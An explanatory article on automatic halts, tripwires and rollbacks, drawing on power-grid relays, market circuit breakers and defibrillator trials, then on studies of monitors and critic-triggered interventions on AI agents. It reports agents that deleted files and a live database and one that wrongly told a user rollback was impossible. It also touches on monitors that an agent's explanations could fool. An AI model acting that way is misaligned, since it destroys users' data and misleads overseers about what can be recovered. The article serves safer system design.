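# When automatic halts and rollbacks cause harm, and how to design safer ones for AI agents

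## What an automatic trigger is and the two ways it can fail

An automatic trigger is a rule in a machine or program that monitors a measurement and acts without waiting for a person when the measurement crosses a limit. Some engineers call the rule a tripwire and each firing a trip. Triggers disconnect faulty power lines, pause trading when share prices collapse and take broken servers out of use. Companies now also put them on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The main advantage of triggers is speed, since a short circuit can damage equipment before an operator can respond. Triggers can fail in two ways: they can fire when nothing is wrong, or they can fire for a good reason but leave the system they stopped in a worse condition than before.

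### The four parts of a trigger

Every trigger has a signal, a limit, an action and a reset. The signal is the quantity the trigger measures, the limit is the value at which it fires, and the action is what it does when it fires. The reset is the return to normal operation, by a machine or a person.

On the electricity grid, the usual trigger is a protective relay, which measures the current, voltage and impedance on a power line. Impedance is roughly the ratio of voltage to current, and it drops sharply in a short circuit. When the readings pass the relay's settings, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open and cut off the line. IEEE's *Circuit breakers*, an overview from the electrical engineers' professional body, puts the time needed to clear a fault at two to five cycles of the alternating current, or about 33 to 83 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. On many transmission lines, the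 breaker then closes again automatically after a brief pause, because some faults, such as a flashover caused by lightning, disappear once the current stops. Restoring power is risky when the cause is still there. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment*, from a body that oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States, warns that operators who rush to re-energise equipment without a proper diagnosis can get the same wrong trip again.

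US stock exchanges have a trigger that covers the whole market. Its signal is the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since the previous day's close, and its limits are 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the halts and reopenings work. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes if it happens between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. The reset after a 15-minute halt is an auction, in which each exchange gathers buy and sell orders and finds a price at which trading can restart. On 9 March 2020 the index crossed 7 per cent at 9:34:13 a.m., and the reopening auctions began at 9:49:13.

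Such a halt is larger and less tidy than the rule suggests. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021), the New York Stock Exchange reports that each halt in March 2020 stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Futures on the same shares trade on a different exchange, CME, where staff had to impose the halt by hand after hearing of it on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

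A cloud health check works on a smaller scale. A busy website runs on many servers, and a program called a load balancer shares the incoming requests among them. Every few seconds, it also sends each server a small test request. The signal is the server's reply, and the limit is perhaps two or three failures in a row. The action is to stop sending requests to that server, which usually keeps running. Once the server passes enough tests, the load balancer starts sending it requests again.

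Each of these devices relies on a signal that is only a proxy for what people care about. A server can pass its test and still not work properly for users, or miss a test because it is busy with useful work. The stock index has a similar weakness just after the market opens. On 16 March 2020 it had fallen more than 7 per cent one second after the opening, before the vast majority of its shares had completed their opening auctions. The Working Group examined these early halts and recommended keeping the rule unchanged.

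### What a trigger does when it fires

The exchange rule is a halt in the strict sense. It stops activity but does not undo what has already happened, so shares sold at 9:33 stay sold. A relay isolates one part, cutting it off so that the rest can keep running. A load balancer also isolates, but in the same step it fails over, moving work from the part it has classified as unhealthy to other parts. Isolating a line on the power grid has a similar side effect, intended or not, because the power the line was carrying shifts to other lines.

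A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state or version. Rollbacks are common in software releases, where a deployment tool restores the previous version if errors rise after an update. Of these actions, only a rollback undoes anything, and it undoes only changes inside the system that holds the saved copy.

### Triggers on AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step. It sometimes runs for hours, often without anyone approving each step. The tools might include a web browser, a company's database or a payment service.

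The simplest signal to monitor is errors. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, a page of Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance for people who build agents, recommends an automatic cutoff for every outside service that an agent depends on. In its sample settings, the cutoff fires when half of the calls in a 60-second window fail or when five calls in a row time out, then tests the service every 30 seconds for recovery. In the meantime, the agent falls back on another tool that does the same job, then on a reduced service, and finally on a person. The cutoff protects the outside service as well as the agent, because agents without one keep calling a service that is already failing and add to its load.

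Other triggers are based on the agent's own behaviour. Operators commonly cap the money or computing time an agent can use, which catches an agent stuck in a loop. They also count the actions that a permission system denies, because a run of denials suggests that the agent has misunderstood its task or is looking for a way round the rules. Many systems add a monitor, often a second language model, that scores how suspicious the agent's actions look, and the trigger fires when the score passes a threshold. Unlike resource use and denials, which anyone can check by counting, this score is a model's judgement and can be wrong.

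The term "circuit breaker" has several meanings. Besides the electrical switch and the exchange halt, it is the usual name for a software pattern that Michael Nygard popularised in *Release It!* (2007), and the cutoff in the Amazon guidance follows that pattern closely. While the breaker is "closed", calls to another service go through. After too many failures it "opens" and calls fail immediately. After a wait, it lets a trial call through to test whether the service has recovered and the breaker can close again. In 2024 Andy Zou and colleagues gave the same name to a method of training language models, which alters a model's internal representations so that processing that would lead to harmful output breaks down before producing it. This method is not a trigger in the sense that matters for halts and rollbacks, because it changes the model before anyone uses it and involves no outside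 measurement, no halt of a running system and no reset.

### False trips and missed trips

Most equipment is unreliable only in that it can stop working, but the encyclopedia article *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of* explains that a relay can be unreliable in two ways. A false trip occurs when the relay trips without a danger that called for it, and a missed trip occurs when it fails to trip despite such a danger.

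Relay engineers have a name for avoiding each error. Dependability is the degree of certainty that a relay will trip when it should, and security, which here is unrelated to hacking, is the degree of certainty that it will not trip when it should not. Electropedia's *security of protection* (1995), an entry in the standard international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines security as a probability under given conditions over a given length of time. Both limits matter because a relay that never trips wrongly in calm weather may do so in a storm, and a false trip is more likely over a year than over an hour.

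American grid companies have to report both errors, which they call misoperations, so there are good figures on how often each occurs. Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, analysed reports from 2016 to 2020. Unnecessary trips made up 95.5 per cent of misoperations and failures to trip 3.1 per cent. The other 1.4 per cent were slow trips, where a relay operated so late that another piece of equipment's protection operated as well. More than half of all misoperations were unnecessary trips during a real fault elsewhere, which another relay was supposed to clear. This is why the definition of a false trip has to include the words "that called for it".

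Relays can trip falsely at any time but can miss a trip only during a fault, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't prove that they are too sensitive. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) notes that missed trips on the western grid also tend to be worse, because the fault stays on the system for longer than the design allows and more distant equipment has to clear it. ReliabilityFirst describes a 2024 case in which a protection system failed to disconnect a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. Errors of both kinds together are a small share of what relays do. In the last quarter of 2025, the western grid had 53 misoperations, against 1,223 operations.

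Many of these errors begin with human mistakes. Incorrect settings caused 41 per cent of the western grid's misoperations in 2024, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). In these cases the relay may work properly but have the wrong limit.

Even when the limit is chosen carefully, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016), a work on particle accelerators, gives a simple example in which two sensors guard the same device. If the trigger fires only when both sensors detect danger, false trips are rare, but one faulty sensor is enough to leave the device unprotected. If it fires when either sensor detects danger, the device is well protected but false trips are frequent.

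Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet periods and misses 1 per cent of dangers, independently of the other. Requiring both to agree cuts false trips to 0.01 per cent but raises missed trips to 1.99 per cent. Accepting an alarm from either one swaps those two figures. With three such sensors and a rule that at least two must agree, both error rates are about 0.03 per cent. Extra sensors can therefore reduce both errors, but only to the extent that they fail independently, and three sensors on one faulty cable are not much better than one.

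Better analysis of the same measurements can help too. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compared four fault detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line. Each detector judged readings in 20-millisecond windows. Every detector's limit was set to allow about one false trip per thousand fault-free windows, and the test then counted the faulty windows it missed once a fault had developed. The best detector, a machine-learning model built from many small decision trees, missed 0.007 per cent. A simpler, linear machine-learning model missed 1.99 per cent, and a basic check for unbalanced current missed 38 per cent. The two machine-learning models had looked almost identical on a standard measure of overall accuracy, with both scoring above 0.999.

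In the same experiment, the detectors gave false indications in only 0.12 to 0.16 per cent of readings just after a fault had cleared, but between 11 and 19 per cent of the simulated episodes contained at least one, because each episode involved several hundred overlapping readings. Every episode included a fault, so the experiment did not test how the detectors behave during harmless disturbances such as routine switching. False trips accumulate in the same way when a monitor scores every action an agent takes, so a very low rate per action may still affect a noticeable share of tasks.

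### Whether a stopped system is safe

A trigger can avoid both errors and still do harm if it leaves the system in a dangerous condition. A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no harm to itself or to those who depend on it. Stopping a system does not guarantee a safe state, and Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015) notes that designers should define the safe conditions for each application. The IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, in a glossary for the drilling industry, reproduces an international definition with a note that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process. It also notes that a state that is safe in one respect can make a different accident more likely.

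An overload relay cuts the power to a motor that is drawing too much current. *Employee Killed When He Fell 6 Floors Into Elevator Pit*, a record from the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, describes a 1991 case in which such a relay tripped and stopped a lift between the sixth and seventh floors with a man inside. Stopping was probably right for the motor, but the man then opened the inner door, kicked open the heavy outer one and jumped for the landing. The outer door swung back and pushed him into the shaft, and the fall killed him.

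He might have lived if he had waited for help, but people in a stuck lift do try to get out, and a designer who calls the stopped lift safe has to account for that. Waiting can also be dangerous. The trade publication Facilitiesnet describes a lift in a Philadelphia tower that lost power when an electrical breaker tripped. Fourteen people spent more than three hours inside, in temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit, and found it hard to breathe. The shaft had no exits between the 3rd and 21st floors. A lift is in a safe state when it is level with a landing and its doors can open, but cutting the power at an arbitrary moment will usually stop it somewhere else.

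Suppose an agent is moving $500 between accounts at two different banks, and a trigger halts it after it debits the first account but before it credits the second. The halt may be justified, for example because the agent has used up its budget. But a halt doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so the money stays missing from both accounts until somebody notices. Inside a single bank, the database would normally treat the debit and the credit as one transaction that either completes or has no effect. An agent working through two separate services usually has no such protection, and if someone restarts the task from the beginning, it may debit the first account again.

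This agent is in a safe state before the debit and after the credit. If a halt falls between the two, a person or program has to finish the transfer or take a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that can't be erased. Here that would mean paying the $500 back into the first account. The AWS guidance recommends building such steps into the software that manages an agent's recovery. They depend on a record of the agent's progress that survives the halt.

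## When a trigger does more harm than good

If a trigger halts an agent in the middle of a $500 bank transfer, somebody has to find the missing money, whether or not the halt was justified. That is worth the trouble if the agent was about to empty the account. If the agent was working normally, the halt only caused a problem. The value of a trigger therefore depends partly on how many of its halts are false alarms. When danger is rare, nearly all of them can be false alarms, even with a good detector.

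### Why rare dangers produce mostly false trips

Suppose one in every 10,000 actions an agent takes is dangerous. A detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous actions and gives a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of the safe ones. In a million actions, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives false alarms on about 5,000 of the 999,900 safe actions. The trigger therefore fires roughly 5,100 times, and it stops a real danger in fewer than 2 per cent of those cases.

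People tend to find this surprising because the detector sounds 99 per cent accurate. But that figure is the chance of an alarm when there is danger. Someone looking at an alarm wants to know the chance that the danger is real, which also depends on how common danger is (the base rate). If one action in 100 were dangerous, the same detector would trip correctly 9,900 times and falsely 4,950 times in a million actions, so two-thirds of its trips would be right.

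At the lower base rate, catching every dangerous action would add just one correct trip. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.01 per cent would help far more, because it would leave about 100 false trips and make roughly half of all trips correct.

A trigger that is usually wrong can still be worth having. If a false trip takes a minute of somebody's time and a dangerous action would wipe a company's records, 50 false trips are acceptable for each dangerous action stopped. This reasoning assumes that a correct trip prevents the harm and a false one only causes a delay. Recent experiments on AI agents give reason to doubt both assumptions.

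### The disruption and recovery rule

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when it pays to interrupt an agent that seems to be failing. They imagine an agent attempting the same tasks twice, once alone and once with a trigger that steps in when a second model, the critic, predicts failure. Three numbers describe the result:

- p is the share of tasks the agent fails when it works alone.
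- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes when the trigger is on.
- d, the disruption rate, is the share of the agent's successes that become failures when the trigger is on.

The trigger gains p × r of all tasks. The agent would have succeeded at a share 1 − p without help, and the trigger loses a fraction d of those. So:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

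The trigger helps when this is above zero, which means p·r > d − p·d. Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p·(r + d) > d, and therefore:

p > d / (r + d)

If a trigger is as likely to ruin a good attempt as to rescue a bad one, it helps only when the agent would otherwise fail more than half its tasks.

In one run, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, answered 58 of 100 questions correctly without the trigger. With the trigger on, it recovered 7 of its 42 failures and lost 11 of its 58 successes. The share of failures recovered, r, was therefore about 0.17, and the share of successes lost, d, was about 0.19, which puts the limit at about 0.53. The agent's failure rate of 0.42 was below that limit, and the trigger left it with four fewer correct answers.

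When all three numbers come from the same runs, the formula has to match the result because it only restates the counts. It becomes a prediction when someone measures r and d on a few tasks and applies them to tasks the agent has not yet tried. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the trigger. The operator should turn the trigger on only if p is above the limit by a safe margin.

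One test of this rule used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In a 50-task pilot, the Qwen agent completed only 10.7 per cent of the chores alone, so its failure rate, p, was about 0.89. The recovery rate was 0.12 and the disruption rate 0.56, which puts the limit at 0.56 / 0.68, or 0.82. Since p is above this limit, the rule predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The trigger ruined more than half of the chores the agent would have finished, but there were so few of these that it still produced a net gain.

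The full test of 202 chores also showed a gain, but a smaller one, with the best version of the trigger raising success from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent. Rollback, which had done best in the pilot, added 2.1 points, while the pilot's r and d would have predicted about 8. This gap is unsurprising because the pilot's estimate of d rests on very few cases (10.7 per cent of 50 chores is about five successes per run). Vasudev and colleagues treat even the 2.8-point gain as evidence only of the effect's direction, because it is close to the smallest effect their test could detect. They also warn against applying r and d from one kind of task to another, which they did not test.

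### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The critic in these experiments was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at two sets of problems, HotPotQA and GAIA. HotPotQA questions require facts from more than one document, and GAIA tasks are assorted jobs for an AI assistant, such as finding something on the web. The researchers labelled each step by whether the attempt it came from eventually succeeded.

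On tasks that were not in its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it would rate a random step from a failed attempt as riskier than a random step from a successful one 94 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

The trigger fired when the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60 per cent. In one version, the software undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the other, it left the action in place and warned the agent that it might be failing. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants by running each version with and without a correction for overconfidence in the critic's scores. On each task, the agent could take up to 15 actions and the trigger could intervene up to three times.

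The table uses figures from Vasudev and colleagues to show the percentage of tasks each agent solved alone, followed by its result with the most favourable of the four variants.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

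On HotPotQA, the same critic lowered the MiniMax agent's score by about 26 points but did not lower the GLM agent's. The GAIA results are noisier because there were only 30 tasks, but the MiniMax agent's 30-point loss is too large to attribute to chance. The trigger helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents failed most of the time anyway.

Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first step or two, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, but the trigger fired and the agent started searching instead of giving it. The search set off another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the trigger on, the share of HotPotQA questions that the MiniMax agent left unanswered rose from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent.

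Vasudev and colleagues tried six values for the critic's threshold, between 0.4 and 0.9, with the Qwen agent on HotPotQA. The agent did worse at all six than it did working alone. They also replaced the critic with random interruptions at the same frequency. The agent then solved 49 per cent of the questions, compared with 51 per cent with the critic and 57 per cent alone. Random interruptions therefore lowered the score by 8 points, and the critic's judgement recovered only about 2 of them. A hypothetical critic that interrupted only the attempts that were going to fail would have added only 4 to 8 points.

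The critic did only slightly better than chance despite its high score, possibly because the score came from 1,372 steps in only 21 tasks, and long failed attempts contribute many steps. A critic can do well on such a test and still misjudge the first step of a new task, which is where the harm occurred.

The explanation in terms of r and d is less certain than the success rates. In an appendix, Vasudev and colleagues list 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for the MiniMax agent across HotPotQA and GAIA. Those counts would leave its success rate almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with losses of 26 and 30 points. The success rates are better evidence than the counts because the paper gives them run by run. Stronger agents may still cope better with interruptions, although the larger models in this experiment were not consistently more robust than the small one.

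### Detecting a fault and knowing what will help

Another weakness of comparing whole runs is that some of the recoveries and disruptions will be due to luck, because an agent may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. The MiniMax agent, working alone, solved 61, 69 and 62 of the same 100 questions on three runs.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, dealt with this by splitting single runs in two. They also used ALFWorld, with an agent built on Qwen3-14B that always picked its most likely next word, so that the same history would lead to the same behaviour. A quarter of the way through a chore, they sometimes gave the agent stale information, such as a description of the room from two actions earlier. They then made two copies of the run. In one, the agent carried on, while in the other, the software first ran an extra "look" command and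 showed the agent the result. Since the copies were otherwise identical, any difference in the outcome came from the extra look.

Looking around a room is about as mild as an intervention can be, yet it did harm. Of 93 chores that the agent would have completed with correct information, it failed six after an immediate extra look. Xiao and colleagues also included 13 chores that the agent would have failed, and across all 106, the look rescued two and harmed six.

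With stale information, the look rescued 17 of the 106 chores and harmed ten. The net gain is seven chores, or 6.6 percentage points, and the uncertainty range includes no effect. An operator who saw only this average gain would not know that the look changed the outcome of a quarter of the chores, or that more than a third of those changes were for the worse.

Finding a fault is also not enough to know which response will help. In a further test, Xiao and colleagues made the agent look around but hid what it saw. This rescued eight of the ten chores that the full look had rescued, so most of the rescues didn't depend on the fresh information. Just asking the agent to rethink its plan did little when its information was stale, and cut success by about 15 points when its information was correct.

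They then built a trigger that estimates whether the agent has received bad information and, separately, the chance of success with and without a fresh look. It fires only if there is probably a fault and the look seems likely to help, and it counts possible harm twice as heavily as possible rescue. They tested it on 75 new chores, each under four conditions: correct information, slightly stale, more stale and missing. The trigger raised success from 70.3 to 73.3 per cent, with 11 rescues and two harms. It never fired when the information was correct. It fired only once in 75 runs with missing information, and the agent completed 72 per cent of those chores without help.

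A plain fault detector, set to fire about as often, gained two points, with six rescues and no harms. The one-point difference between the two triggers could easily be chance, and if one harm counts for more than two and a half rescues, the plain detector did better. The experiment is good evidence that a correct alarm can lead to a harmful response, but weaker evidence that a trigger can learn to tell when the response will do harm.

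### When a missed failure costs more than a disruption

A serious objection to drawing safety lessons from these experiments is that they count unfinished tasks. A safety trigger exists to stop the rare action that does lasting damage, such as deleting a customer database, and an operator might accept many unfinished tasks to prevent one such action.

The rule can take account of this. Suppose one missed failure costs as much as k disruptions. The gain from the trigger is then k·p·r, the loss is still (1 − p)·d, and the trigger is worth having when:

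p > d / (k·r + d)

With the ALFWorld pilot's figures, the limit falls from 82 per cent to about 32 per cent when k = 10, and to 0.56 / (12 + 0.56), or about 4.5 per cent, when k = 100. So a trigger can be clearly harmful by one measure and still be well worth having by another.

High stakes do not justify every trigger, though. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a trigger with the pilot's r and d does more good than harm only if a missed danger is about 47,000 times as harmful as a disruption. For the detector in the first example, with r at 0.99 and d at 0.005, a ratio of about 50 is enough. No value of k justifies a trigger that always fires too late to prevent the damage.

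The pilot's figures may also be wrong for a safety trigger. On ALFWorld, a recovery counts only if the agent then finishes the chore. A halt that stops an agent from deleting a database succeeds even if the agent never finishes anything, so r could be much higher than 0.12. But a disruption can also do more harm than a lost chore. A false trip that stops a lift between floors, or an agent halfway through a payment, may cause the kind of harm the trigger was meant to prevent. An operator has to measure r and d for the actual danger and response, which is difficult when the danger is rare.

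The value of k is a judgement, and anyone who sets it high enough can defend almost any trigger, so it helps to write the figure down where others can dispute it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, does something similar for protective relays. Its *Misoperations Impact Score* rates each error out of 1, and 40 per cent of the score depends on the type of error. In that part, a failure to trip during a fault gets a weight of 1, while an unnecessary trip gets 0.667 if there was a fault elsewhere at the time and 0.333 if there was none. The rest depends on the voltage, the equipment and the cause.

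For a 345-kilovolt line with a broken relay, a failure to trip during a fault scores about 0.84, and an unnecessary trip in quiet conditions scores about 0.57. That ratio is about 1.5 to 1, far below 100 to 1. The score is meant for tracking trends and doesn't measure costs in money, but it shows that these engineers regard false trips as a real danger to the grid. More distant relays also limit the harm from a missed trip, because they usually clear the fault. A higher ratio would be justified for an AI agent with no second safeguard behind its trigger.

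### How often relays trip wrongly

Records of false and missed trips cover thousands of relays over many years. NERC counts misoperations for the whole set of protective equipment on one part of the grid, such as a line or a transformer, not for each relay. If one relay in the set fails but another does the job properly and on time, NERC counts the set as having worked.

The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of operations. NERC's *MIDAS In Depth Training* (2021), a course for the companies that submit the data, counts correct trips, unintended trips and failures to trip as operations. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), North American companies reported 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations in 2024, or 5.6 per cent, down from 6.4 per cent in 2020. That is about 17 correct operations for every misoperation, whereas the detector in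 the first example had about 50 false trips for every correct one.

It is easier for a relay to detect a short circuit than for a monitor to judge what an agent is doing, because a short circuit causes a large, sudden change in current and voltage. The two figures also use different denominators. A false-alarm rate divides false alarms by all the occasions when nothing was wrong. The misoperation rate leaves out occasions when a relay correctly stayed idle, so ten years without a fault or a trip don't affect it.

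The rate of relay mistakes can be misleading because it is the number of mistakes divided by the number of operations, so it can rise when relays operate less often. ReliabilityFirst finds higher rates in the first and last quarters of the year, when there are fewer operations. In autumn, for example, there is less lightning and fewer trees touch the lines, so a higher rate may not mean that the relays are performing worse. In the north-eastern region, the rate rose from 8.3 per cent in 2023 to 12.3 per cent in 2024. NERC attributes this to both fewer operations and more mistakes. The extra mistakes had several causes, including floods and a change in how one company reported them.

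The rate for a single region can also vary from year to year. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) puts it at 6.0 per cent for 2025, up from 4.6 per cent in 2024, against a five-year average of 5.5 per cent. Companies could not find the cause of 17 per cent of the 2025 errors. NERC's impact score gives more weight to unknown causes than to broken equipment, because a company that doesn't know what went wrong cannot stop it from happening again.

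The accuracy of the reports depends on how well the companies investigate. In ReliabilityFirst's area, companies report every quarter, and a group of industry engineers checks the reports and sends back comments. ReliabilityFirst says that companies often leave the entry uncorrected or forget to update it after finding the cause. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* describes similar work at the body that oversees the grid in the Midwest. Its staff resolved inconsistencies in the data, then met individually with the companies responsible for about 80 per cent of the region's errors over five years.

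Errors can do harm even when they are rare. Although roughly 94 per cent of operations are correct, 34 of the 60 significant transmission disturbances that NERC counted in 2024 involved at least one misoperation. Some of that overlap is expected, because a large disturbance tests many relays at once.

To get comparable figures, an operator of AI agents would have to record correct and missed trips as well as false ones. Missed trips are the hardest to count because nothing draws attention to them at the time.

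### Defibrillators that wait longer

Medical researchers have directly tested whether a trigger works better when it fires less readily. When the heart rate crosses a limit, an implanted defibrillator either paces the heart with rapid small pulses or shocks it. It can fire unnecessarily when the heart is beating fast for a harmless reason. The shock is painful, and either treatment can disturb a heart that was in no danger.

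*Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss et al., 2012) reports the results of the MADIT-RIT trial, which randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings for an implanted defibrillator. The patients were at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one. With the conventional setting, the device treated heart rates of 170 beats a minute or more, after a delay of 2.5 seconds or less. With the high-rate setting, it treated only rates of 200 or more. With the delayed setting, it waited 60 seconds at rates from 170 to 199 and 12 seconds at rates from 200 to 249, and acted quickly only at 250 or above.

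Over an average of 1.4 years, 20 per cent of patients with the conventional setting received treatment they didn't need, compared with 4 per cent with the high-rate setting and 5 per cent with the delayed one. Most of this treatment was pacing. The death rate was also higher with the conventional setting, at 6.6 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent with the high-rate setting and 4.3 per cent with the delayed one.

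The more cautious settings clearly reduced false trips, but their effect on deaths is less certain because only 71 patients died in the whole trial. The high-rate setting could plausibly have reduced the risk of death by anything from 15 to 76 per cent, and the reduction with the delayed setting could be due to chance. The trial also did not establish why fewer patients died. But if the more cautious settings had left many dangerous rhythms untreated, deaths should have risen, and there was no sign of that. Treatment of genuinely abnormal rhythms also fell by more than half, which suggests that many of those rhythms would have stopped on their own.

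Every patient in the trial had a working defibrillator that still acted on very fast rhythms, so the results support setting a better limit and waiting longer, but not removing the device. A longer wait isn't always better. When Vasudev and colleagues let the critic interrupt the Qwen agent only after its fifth step, success on HotPotQA rose from 51 to 53 per cent, still below the 57 per cent the agent achieved without the critic. On ALFWorld, the same delay eliminated the gain. Waiting helps when most early alarms are false or the trouble tends to pass by itself, and a trial run of the trigger can show whether either is true.

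### Voting between detectors

Raising the limit or waiting longer usually leads to more missed trips. A two-out-of-three vote, as in the earlier three-sensor example, can reduce both false and missed trips.

Suppose each detector gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe cases and misses 5 per cent of dangerous ones. If the detectors make mistakes independently, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong in the same case is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, where e is the error rate of one detector. The first term is the chance that exactly two are wrong, and the second is the chance that all three are. This gives about 0.03 per cent for false alarms and about 0.7 per cent for missed dangers. In the first example, that false-alarm rate would mean about 300 false trips in a million actions instead of 5,000.

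Most of that improvement disappears if the detectors make mostly the same mistakes. Suppose that in 4 per cent of dangerous cases all three detectors miss the danger for the same reason, and that their remaining mistakes are independent. Each detector still misses 5 per cent, but the vote now misses just over 4 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent. Three identical detectors would miss 5 per cent, the same as one detector alone.

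This is a practical problem for AI agents, because the easiest way to get three monitors is to give the same language model three different sets of instructions. The copies have the same training, so they tend to miss the same problems, and wording that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

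An operator can check whether detectors tend to fail together by running them on the same known cases and counting the shared failures. Adding different kinds of signals will probably help more than adding copies of one monitor. For example, an agent whose explanations fool the monitor may still hit a spending cap or a limit on denied actions.

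## Rollbacks that do not restore the earlier state

Better detectors reduce false trips, but a correct alarm can still lead to harm if the trigger responds with a rollback. A rollback sounds like the safest response because the system has already been in the earlier state once. It is safe only if four things are true:

- The earlier state was good.
- The saved copy of that state is still intact.
- The world has not moved on since then.
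- The mechanism that restores the state works.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a similar list for AI agents. On this list, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. The list covers only whether someone can get back to the earlier state, so an operator also has to ask whether that state was any good and whether to go back to it.

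### When the earlier state was bad

In July 2012 the US broker Knight Capital installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' share orders to the exchanges. A technician had missed the eighth. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. The function broke a large order into small ones and stopped when the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the rest, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete.

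On 1 August, orders with the flag began to arrive. Seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg and kept buying and selling. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by uninstalling the new code from the seven working servers. This made things worse, because the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC gives no separate figure for the damage done by the reversal.

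Knight's staff made this decision without an automatic trigger. Knight had no automatic rule to halt the order system when it behaved abnormally, and an early halt would have been much more useful than a rollback. But a deployment tool that restores the previous version when errors rise relies on the assumption Knight's staff made, that the newest change is the cause. The old code had been harmless for years because nobody was sending it orders with the flag. An earlier version with a good record may still be unable to handle the system's current inputs.

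An AI agent's saved state may be bad because the mistake happened before the save. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure usually became visible much later. An automatic rollback to the most recent checkpoint would often restore the error too.

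Going back further doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. These figures are a model's judgements about restores that nobody carried out, so they are only a rough guide. Agents also sometimes undo correct work when someone falsely blames them for an error.

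### When the saved copy is missing

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move destroyed a file. When the user asked the agent to reverse the operation, it had no files to move back.

In another case Vanlightly describes, an agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database and told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. Both agents were wrong about what still existed, so an operator should check for a saved copy directly instead of asking the agent that caused the damage.

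Often an action can be reversed only if the earlier state was saved beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a database and, with it, the information needed to reverse the deletion. The paper proposes building each of an agent's tools in three parts. The first saves everything a reversal would need, the second performs the action, and the third can restore the saved state at any time until the agent's session ends. If the saving step fails, the software should not treat the action as reversible.

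### When the world has moved on

On 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut the link between two parts of GitHub's network on the US East Coast for 43 seconds. GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept records such as comments and login details in East Coast databases, with copies on the West Coast. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), its failover software responded by making the West Coast databases the main ones. When the link came back, GitHub's applications began writing new data to the West Coast.

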